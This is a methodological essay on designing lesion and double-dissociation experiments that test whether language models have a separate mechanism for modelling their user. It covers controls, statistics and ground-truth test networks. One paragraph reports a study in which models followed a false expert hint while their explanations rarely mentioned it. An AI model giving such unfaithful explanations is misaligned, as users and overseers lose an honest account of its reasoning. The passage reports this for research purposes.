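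They then set these heads in Qwen to zero, followed by high-ranking heads in two other layers. Another language model rated how strongly the replies expressed the persona, and the ratings fell sharply. Removing random heads had no such effect. MMLU scores and coherence ratings stayed stable, and the model followed instructions as well as before until the heads in the third of these layers were removed. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the heads are specialised for style and persona and distinct from the circuits for factual knowledge and instruction following.

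The main experiments did not include the reverse lesion, which would damage factual knowledge or instruction following while leaving the persona intact, so the persona may just be easier to disrupt. This is plausible because a system prompt that makes a chatbot evil or helpless pushes it away from its usual behaviour, and a small disturbance may be enough to let it return.

MMLU is also a poor comparison skill here. In another of their experiments, steering the models strongly enough to make their text incoherent changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5% for all but one persona. If a model can pass a test while producing incoherent text, passing it after a lesion is weak evidence that the lesion was selective. The stable coherence ratings are better evidence of selectivity.

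Their results also suggest that the separation is incomplete. When they steered the models towards harmful personas, targeting the three heads sometimes reduced MMLU and instruction-following scores more than steering the residual stream did. They infer that harmful replies depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning and following instructions. In two larger models, such heads appeared in several layers.

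For user modelling, it matters whether the same heads help a model adapt its style to its user. A model that takes its user for a child might need these heads to write simply. Ablating them could then make its replies too difficult even though it still represented the user as a child. A test based on style would wrongly count this as a loss of the user model. A question about the exchange rate would be less likely to produce this error, because the answer depends on what the model has inferred about the user and hardly at all on how the model writes.

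### Language circuits and two measures of sharing

The comparison with language comes from a long-running debate about the human brain. Some neuroscientists argue that one network handles language and other regions handle reasoning and social thought. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks test the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects and giving the plural of an invented word. Another five test what people use language for, such as tracking which box holds an apple or naming a country's capital.

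For each task, they found a circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced activations elsewhere with ones from a different example. They compared circuits first by their overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. For circuits of $n_1$ and $n_2$ connections that have $s$ in common, this is

$$\frac{s}{n_1+n_2-s}.$$

Judged by circuit overlap, the models have no unified language network. If they had one, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap a lot with each other and very little with those for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 across the two groups.

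An overlap of 0.11 is far higher than the roughly 0.005 expected for two random circuits that each contain 1% of a model's connections. Differences in circuit size also limit how high the overlap can be. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections, and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their overlap would be only 0.24.

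Hanna and colleagues also tested whether each circuit could perform the other tasks. They measured this with

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing},$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance on a task, $m_C$ is its performance when only the circuit works normally, and $m_\varnothing$ is its performance when nothing does. This time they found a divide. Circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did better on other functional tasks.

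Both results can be true if the circuits share a few important connections. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each, with 20 in common, have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 carry most of the signal for both tasks, each circuit may still perform the other's task well. Counting connections treats them all as equally important, whereas running a circuit on another task reflects what its connections contribute.

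The same could happen with circuits for inferring the user's nationality and the neighbour's. Low overlap would suggest separate mechanisms, but if each circuit could perform the other's task, the parts they don't share might matter little. It would be sensible to choose the measure before seeing the results, since a researcher could otherwise find support for either conclusion.

Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because language models are generally poor at it and circuits are easiest to find for tasks that models do well. We therefore can't tell from their divide between form and function which side user modelling would fall on.

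They also criticise an earlier method of finding a language network, which selects the neurons whose activity differs most between sentences and lists of non-words. A few neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so they are likely to show the largest differences in almost any comparison. Setting them to zero can severely impair the whole model. Selecting neurons by how much their activity differs between French and Japanese users could pick out these same neurons. Lesioning them would impair user modelling, but probably grammar and recall as well, which is a good reason to test a distant skill alongside a close one.

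### When two measures fall together

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on the same parts of the model as the answer itself, which would be evidence of a shared mechanism. They studied eight models on five sets of questions, most of them about facts. Each model answered every question 32 times, and the researchers trained a probe on its last layer to predict the share of correct answers. They used the probe's prediction as the measure of confidence.

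In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question and then restored the original activations at one place in the model at a time. If accuracy and confidence share a mechanism, each restoration should bring both back by the same proportion:

$$\frac{m_\ell - m_0}{m_1 - m_0} = \frac{p_\ell - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the correct answer and $p$ is the probe's confidence. The subscript 0 means the subject is blank, 1 means the question is intact, and $\ell$ means the researchers have restored the activations at location $\ell$. For example, if restoring a layer brings accuracy halfway back, it should do the same for confidence. The two measures largely responded to the same restorations and to the same ablations of whole attention or MLP blocks.

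A model's confidence can rise while its accuracy falls, although the two usually move together. Asked who owns Google Street View, a model became more confident when the researchers restored the word "Google", but the probability it gave to the correct answer, also "Google", fell below what it had been with the subject blank. This often happened when the question contained its own answer.

The experiment is better at detecting separate blocks than separate heads or directions. Disrupting a block needed only for confidence would have lowered one measure but not the other. Two groups of heads in the same block, one for each measure, would have looked like a shared mechanism. Because the probe reads the activations from which the model produces its answer, an earlier disturbance could easily affect both measures.

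The same design would suit user modelling. An experimenter could blank out the hints about the user's and the neighbour's nationalities in matched conversations, then restore one head or neuron at a time and measure how much each one helps the model recover each nationality. If the effects on the two nationalities were closely proportional across many components, that would favour a shared mechanism for inferring things about people, provided that a distant skill, such as recalling a capital, depended on different components. If recall depended on the same components, the match might only reflect which components matter for everything the model does.

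## Controls that would make a test convincing

A convincing test would make both lesions, measure both skills, and include a control for each rival explanation. It could use a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which already has several candidate components. Researchers have tried most of these controls separately, but nobody has yet combined all of them.

### Two questions about the same text

Suppose a user pastes two posts from a forum about home networks, written by people with different levels of expertise on a five-step scale from child to network engineer. Neither post states its writer's level. The user says that they wrote the first post and their neighbour Dana wrote the second, then asks why the connection keeps dropping. In a matched conversation, the user instead asks for an explanation to forward to Dana. In both conversations, the model chooses among five prewritten explanations, one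 for each level, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

The experimenter then swaps the owners, so that each post belongs to the user in half of the conversations and to Dana in the other half. The user's post comes first as often as Dana's. Across the whole set, the hints about the user and about Dana use the same words, so they match in length, format, topic and difficulty.

This control rules out several of the rival explanations. Both skills rely equally on heads that retrieve text from far back and on components that combine faint hints, so neither can matter more for modeling the user. The model also can't fall back on the user's spelling, because the experimenter writes the rest of the message and puts no hints in it.

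Both skills should start near 80%, and experimenters should measure both on the same posts. Saldaña Ulloa found that in an early version of their test of reading and writing, the reading score reached 100% on one family of items while the writing score stayed at 0% on another. The supposed evidence of dissociation was just the difference between two averages, so it couldn't show whether the abilities fail together.

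One task per skill is not enough, because lesion A might only disrupt how the model adapts technical explanations to the person asking. Other tasks could have the model choose a currency based on a person's nationality and a recipe based on their diet. A lesion to a general user model should impair all three tasks for the user and none for Dana. If it impaired only one, the lesion would have damaged the model's representation of a single attribute of the user.

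The word "mine" is another possible confound, since a component might process first-person words rather than information about the user. In an extra set of conversations, the user could paste a letter in which Dana writes that the first post is "mine". If lesion A also made the model misjudge Dana's expertise in these conversations, the component would not be specific to the user. Testing whether the model can still recall capitals and repeat a passage would check for general damage.

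Experimenters should record the probability the model gives each explanation as well as its choice, and should also let it write its own explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) explains why both kinds of measure are needed. If a model always picks the most probable next word, a small shift in probabilities can leave its text unchanged, so unchanged text doesn't prove that the lesion had no effect. But a shift in probabilities may not produce a difference that users would see.

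### Fixing the lesions before the test

Eftekharizadeh divided questions into three sets: a development set for building the methods, a selection set for settling remaining choices such as which layer to edit, and a test set for a single final analysis. A method that failed on the test set could not be replaced with another, because trying methods in turn until one succeeds is itself a search.

The same division would work for the forum posts, as long as all conversations that use a given post go into the same set. Otherwise the experimenter could choose a lesion because of quirks in a post and then test it on conversations with the same quirks.

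Lesion A can target one of the existing candidates, but lesion B requires a search for parts that matter only for Dana. Eftekharizadeh chose where to intervene based on what the activations represented, without looking at the effects of the intervention. A search for lesion B that selects parts by the damage they cause is less strict, so its statistics have to account for the search.

The experimenter should use the same kind of lesion in both cases and apply each at several strengths, such as removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the targeted signal, to see whether the spared skill gradually declines. Removing more than 100% would reverse the signal, a problem that complicated Yan and colleagues' results.

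Another copy of the model should receive both lesions to test for a reversed association. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* describes a reversed association as uninformative when researchers know whether each score rises or falls with the underlying process, but they may not know this when they lesion a model.

### Random lesions that do comparable harm

Random lesions show how much damage to expect from removing parts of a model without targeting specific ones, but they can easily be too mild. Roll and colleagues removed one of the three MLP matrices from each of the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model, about 104 million weights in total, which cut its replies to less than a twentieth of their normal length. Removing the same number of weights at random left the replies slightly longer than normal. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically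 Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that models could still converse coherently after random damage to 2% of their units, whereas targeted damage of the same size disrupted their replies.

A random lesion should remove the same kind of component as the targeted lesion, from the same layers, and disrupt the model's performance on unrelated text by the same amount. Matching the layers is important because a few layers may be critical for everything the model does. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) instead spreads its targeted lesions proportionally across layers and components, which would be harder for a user model that occupies only a few layers.

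Even a well-matched random direction can be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a false hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The hint made models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the hint. To test whether the explanations still depended on it, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that encoded the hinted answer and edited the activations along that direction.

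In the most promising model, this edit had a clearly larger effect on the explanation than editing a matched random direction, in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled hint labels produced 61–76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the hint named.

A user-modelling experiment needs the same control. The experimenter would shuffle the expertise levels among the posts, fit a direction to the shuffled levels and remove it. If lesion A lowers accuracy by 40 points and the shuffled version lowers it by 28, only 12 points reflect the user's expertise. The experimenter should also measure how much each lesion changes the activations. In a fourth model, Eftekharizadeh found that one effect exceeded its control, but the real and control edits differed in size, which left the result open to doubt.

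Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, offer a formal test for comparing a lesion with random ones. They measured the harm from removing a proposed circuit and from removing each of 100 random circuits. To conclude at the 5% level that the proposed circuit matters more than at least 90% of random ones, they need its removal to do more harm than at least 96 of the 100 random removals. A threshold of 95 would be too low, because a circuit exactly at the 90% mark would reach it about 6% of the time.

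The result of comparing a circuit with random circuits depends on where the random ones come from. Shi and colleagues tested four circuits previously found in trained transformers. All four passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the model, but one failed when they came from the whole model. When the replacement activations came from a slightly altered prompt, for two tasks removing the entire model did less harm than removing the proposed circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate the circuit.

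### What the interaction measures

In the ideal result described at the outset, user modelling scores 40% after lesion A and 75% after lesion B, while the comparison skill scores 76% and 45%. The interaction measures how differently the two lesions affect the two skills:

$$(40-75)-(76-45) = -35-31 = -66 \text{ points}.$$

The 80% starting scores cancel out of the interaction. With 1,000 independent questions for each score, the interaction's standard error is about 2.9 points, so luck in the choice of questions could not explain an interaction of 66 points.

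But a large interaction can come from a single resource. In the earlier example of a resource artefact, the scores on task 1 were 90% and 20% after the two lesions, and the scores on task 2 were 70% and 45%. The interaction is therefore $(90-20)-(70-45)=45$ points.

The size of the interaction therefore doesn't separate the two cases, and converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help:

| | Difference between lesions, first skill | Difference between lesions, second skill | Interaction |
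|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result, points | −35 | +31 | −66 |
| Ideal result, log-odds | −1.50 | +1.35 | −2.86 |
| Resource artefact, points | +70 | +25 | +45 |
| Resource artefact, log-odds | +3.58 | +1.05 | +2.54 |

The two differences have opposite signs only in a full crossover, so the experimenter should test each one separately and require both to be reliable and opposite in sign.

Questions about the same post are not independent, since some posts are harder than others. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter could repeatedly resample whole posts, keeping each post's questions together. This would usually give wider margins of error than treating the questions as independent.

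### The best of a thousand lesions

A lesion's selectivity is the loss it causes in user modelling minus the loss it causes in the comparison skill. Lesion A has a selectivity of $40-4=36$ points and lesion B has $5-35=-30$ points. The gap between them is 66 points, the same as before.

Searching through random lesions can also produce a large gap. If the selectivity of 1,000 random lesions is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points, the most extreme lesion in each direction will typically be about 26 points from zero, which gives an interaction of about 52 points.

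On these assumptions, lesion A would still be impressive, because only about one search in 300 would find a selectivity of 36 points by chance. Lesion B would be less impressive, because about one search in 12 would reach 30 points in its direction by chance. Saldaña Ulloa found that real lesions can have more extreme effects than a bell curve predicts, so it would be safer to compare both lesions with the random lesions themselves.

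Testing on new questions helps only to the extent that measurement noise produced the extreme scores. Suppose each skill has 100 questions and the random lesions leave accuracy on both skills near 60%. Noise alone then gives selectivity a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. Because variances add, the total standard deviation of 8 points implies a standard deviation of only about 4 points from real differences between lesions. A lesion that scored 26 points in the search would average only about 6.5 on new questions.

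With 2,000 questions per skill, the noise falls to about 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is still 8, nearly all of that spread reflects real differences between lesions, and the same lesion would score about 25 on new questions. The lesion would pass the test even if it had hit connections that just happened to matter more for one skill, as some of Plaut's random lesions did.

Experimenters can guard against such accidents by repeating the experiment in models from other training runs. They should turn the original finding into a rule that locates the component without using lesion results, because a new search would find extreme lesions in any model. The rule might select the ten heads that attend most strongly from the end of the prompt to the word "mine". If removing the heads it selects impairs user modelling selectively in most of the new models, the original result is unlikely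 to be an accident.

Models from different training runs can perform equally well but work differently inside. Quirke trained the same small transformer three times to add and subtract, and all three versions learned to do both perfectly. Only one developed a compact internal state that could switch the operation when copied into another problem. So a single failure to replicate would not prove that the original finding was an accident, though it would limit the claim to some models.

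Retraining Llama 3.1 8B from scratch would be expensive, so experimenters could instead repeat only the chatbot training or train several smaller models. Repeating only the chatbot training would leave any chance effects of the original training in place.

### Treating each lesion as a single case

Neuropsychologists have a similar statistical problem when they compare one patient with a group of healthy people. By the conventional criteria, a patient shows a dissociation if one score is abnormally low and the other is in the normal range. If the cutoff is 1.65 standard deviations below the average, a patient who scores 1.7 below on one task and 1.6 below on the other would qualify, although the two scores are almost equally bad.

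Crawford and Garthwaite (2006), in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients whose deficits on two tasks were equal. In the worst scenario, the conventional criteria wrongly classified 55.1% of them as having some form of dissociation.

Crawford's web page *Dissociations* sets out a stricter rule. Once a patient's two scores are on a common scale, the difference between them must itself be unusual compared with the differences among healthy people. The dissociation is classical if the patient has a significant deficit on only one task, and strong if both scores are significantly low but one is much worse. By this rule, lesion A would produce a strong dissociation if the comparison skill's fall from 80% to 76% were significant. Crawford and Garthwaite doubt that the distinction is useful in practice, because most patients with strong dissociations met the criteria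 for classical ones.

In a lesion experiment, matched random lesions can serve as the controls, as healthy people do in patient studies. The experiment should then test whether lesion A's selectivity is unusual among lesions that disturb the model equally. Showing that lesion A does some harm is not enough. Saldaña Ulloa tested each component by resampling the test items, which could detect damage but not whether the damage was unusual, so the method flagged ordinary components.

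If $k$ of $N$ random lesions are at least as selective as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

With 100 random lesions, $p$ can't fall below 0.0099. If the experimenter tests 50 candidates, the Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use, divides the 5% threshold by 50 and requires $p \le 0.001$. That takes at least 999 random lesions, and with exactly 999, the real lesion must be more selective than all of them. If the experimenter also searched for the candidates, the fairest comparison is to repeat the whole search many times on scrambled labels and keep the most selective lesion from each repetition.

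*The R package singcar*, a paper on software for single-case tests, warns that studies of one patient inherently tend to miss real deficits. This problem is easier to avoid with language models, because experimenters can ask as many questions and make as many control lesions as their computers allow.

### Showing that a skill survived

A double dissociation claims that each intervention spares one skill, but a non-significant drop in that skill is not enough to show that it was spared. With 50 questions, a fall from 80% to 70% would not be significant, but the data would be compatible with anything from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 24. A result can fail to reach significance because there is no meaningful effect, or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating non-significance as evidence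 of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

An equivalence test assumes that a skill has changed by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The experimenter first sets limits on how large a loss or gain can be before it matters, then tries to rule out changes beyond them. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a common version that uses two one-sided tests, one for whether any loss is smaller than the limit and one for whether any gain is. At the usual 5% level, the change counts as too small to matter if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits.

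Suppose that lesion A lowers the comparison skill from 80% to 76% on 1,000 questions, with 6% of answers changing from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Because the same questions appear before and after the lesion, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08-0.04^2}{1000}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points},$$

and the 90% interval for the loss runs from 2.5 to 5.5 points. With a limit of 8 points, the skill passes. With a limit of 5, it narrowly fails, and the experimenter would need about 2,100 questions. Lesion B lowers user modelling by exactly 5 points, so no number of questions could show that the loss was below 5.

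The limit therefore matters, and Lakens recommends setting it in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. For a test of separability, a sensible guide is how much the matched random lesions lower the comparison skill. If they also lower it by about 4 points, lesion A's side effect is probably general damage. If they leave it at 80%, the 4-point loss from lesion A suggests that the comparison skill makes some use of the part that lesion A damaged.

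The spared skill should also pass an equivalence test on the probability of the correct answer, because accuracy can stay perfect while the underlying signal weakens, as in the earlier example of two tasks that shared both their parts.

Shi and colleagues reason that removing everything a task needs should leave the damaged model's performance statistically unrelated to the original's. One of their tests therefore passes a circuit if it finds no such relationship after the circuit is removed. Only one of the four discovered circuits passed, but they acknowledge that they did not study how often the test would miss a relationship that was there. With few examples, a poor circuit could pass simply because the test missed the relationship.

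### Networks whose wiring is known

Careful statistics can't show how often the whole procedure would report separate mechanisms in a network that has none. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends checking whether a method can reject a false claim about a system whose design is known. For double dissociations, this means building some networks with separate mechanisms and others with shared ones, then testing both kinds.

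Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with known circuits for *InterpBench*. For each network, they took a simple program, such as one that reverses a sequence, and assigned its steps to particular heads and MLP blocks. During training, they swapped the activations of an assigned part between two inputs and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would. They also swapped activations in the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output.

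The penalty on unassigned parts is essential because, without it, a network could perform the task perfectly while parts outside the intended circuit affected the answer. Mechanisms intended to be separate might then share some parts, and the experimenter would be checking the procedure against an incorrect description of the network.

Each of Gupta and colleagues' networks performs only one task, so experimenters would have to build new ones that judge the expertise of two people. Three designs would be particularly useful:

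- one set of heads handles the user and another handles Dana
- the same heads handle both equally
- the same heads handle both, but the two skills rely on them to different degrees, as in Plaut's network

Someone who doesn't know which network is which should then run the whole procedure, including the search for lesions. Saldaña Ulloa has proposed something similar for reading and writing, using a model with two deliberately separate pathways.

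If the procedure never reports separation in 20 networks with shared mechanisms, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 networks, the upper limit falls to 3%. These tests would provide the probabilities Davies had to invent. If the procedure reports separation in 80% of networks with separate mechanisms and 5% of those with shared mechanisms, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. Someone who initially thought shared mechanisms were ten times as likely as separate ones would then slightly favour separate ones.

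Experimenters can check their method of finding candidates by applying it to networks with no relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's AI equivalent, a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict the sentiment of 300 film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends comparing results from a trained model with those from randomised versions of it, though it calls this a low bar.

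*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, sets a higher threshold by adding comparison networks trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of results from all the comparison networks. The study rejects a simpler control, which shuffles a concept's values across points in space and time. Every smooth concept passed that control easily, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that even irrelevant concepts share.

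Shuffling labels word by word could be too weak a control for user modelling. Words in the same post share a style and a topic, and this shuffling would destroy that shared structure, so almost any real attribute would stand out by comparison. The experimenter should instead give every word in a post the same shuffled label.

### Restoring and transferring activations

If lesion A removes information about the user, restoring the original activations should repair most of the damage. To check that the lesioned part encodes the user's expertise, the experimenter can transfer its activations from a conversation in which the user is a network engineer to one in which the user is a child. The model's explanation for the child should become more technical, while its explanation for another person, Dana, should stay the same.

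A useful control would make the same transfer from a conversation in which Dana is the engineer. If that also made the user's explanation more technical, the part would carry the expertise of whoever the question concerns. Transferring activations from another conversation in which the user is a child should change nothing.

Quirke requires a transfer to change the model's answer, because smaller shifts in probability can come from the surrounding context. A failed transfer is informative only if there are enough trials. In one of Quirke's experiments with combined arithmetic operations, the transferred operation determined the answer in none of 32 trials. This is compatible with a true rate of up to 10.9%, well below the 30% that Quirke had decided beforehand to look for.

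The method must also be able to detect a transferable state when one exists. In the small transformer that had developed such a state, Quirke's intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random edit of the same size. The same check could be run for the forum task on a network built with a separate user model.

### Which results would count

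| Result on new posts | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Each lesion impairs a different skill, the other skill passes its equivalence test even at full removal, and the result recurs in new models | Strong evidence for separate mechanisms |
| Lesion A is selective, but no lesion impairs only inferences about Dana | Weak evidence for separation, because user modelling may simply be more fragile |
| Many different lesions impair both skills in proportion but spare distant skills, and the procedure reliably finds separate mechanisms in the test networks | Evidence for a shared mechanism |
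| The spared skill declines steadily as the lesion grows, by more than after matched random lesions | Evidence for a shared mechanism on which the skills rely unequally |
| Scrambled or matched random lesions produce a similar pattern | Evidence for neither |
| The lesion has no effect, and a new probe can still identify the user's expertise | Evidence for neither, because the lesion may have missed its target |

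A failed search for lesion B would not be strong evidence for a shared mechanism. Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed intervention shows only that this intervention, at this place and strength, did not provide the evidence. The model could store the information in a different form, or in parts the search did not cover. Failure is more informative if the experimenter usually finds separate mechanisms in the test networks, because the experimenter would then be more likely to find them in the language model if it had them.

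A partial result could be more informative than a clean one. If lesion A impaired inferences about the user's expertise but not nationality, the model might have a separate mechanism for expertise. If the lesion impaired inferences about both the user and the author of a first-person letter, the damaged mechanism might represent whoever is speaking. Either result would reveal something about how the model represents people, but neither would establish a general user model.

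### Objections that survive the controls

Backups can create a false double dissociation, and they are the hardest problem to eliminate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that large networks often contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour alone, so experimenters can find support for incompatible explanations of it. Removing a head together with its known backups helps, but experimenters can't be sure they have found them all.

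The description of a component also goes beyond the evidence for it. Swapping the owners of the posts rules out explanations based on the hints, and the letter from Dana rules out a general response to "mine". But a component could still track the person the model is replying to, who is nearly always the user. To separate the two, the experimenter could ask the model to reply directly to Dana on the user's behalf. Even then, the tasks would differ in other ways that need checking, and no list of those differences can be complete.

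Calibration has a similar limit, because the test networks are much smaller and simpler than a language model. A procedure that makes few mistakes on transformers with a handful of heads might make more on a model with over a thousand heads, which has more accidental specialisations to find. Larger test networks would reduce this concern, but the experimenter still has to design their mechanisms, and a language model may use an arrangement that nobody has thought to build.

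The forum task is artificial, since users seldom paste two posts and say which one is theirs. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on prepared statements worked poorly on natural conversations. Testing on natural conversations would be more realistic, but it would bring back the differences that the forum task removes. A chatbot's evidence about its user is mostly the user's own writing, while its evidence about other people is mostly the user's descriptions of them. In ordinary use, a model may therefore learn about its user partly from evidence that it never has about anyone else, and a perfectly matched comparison cannot test how it handles that evidence.
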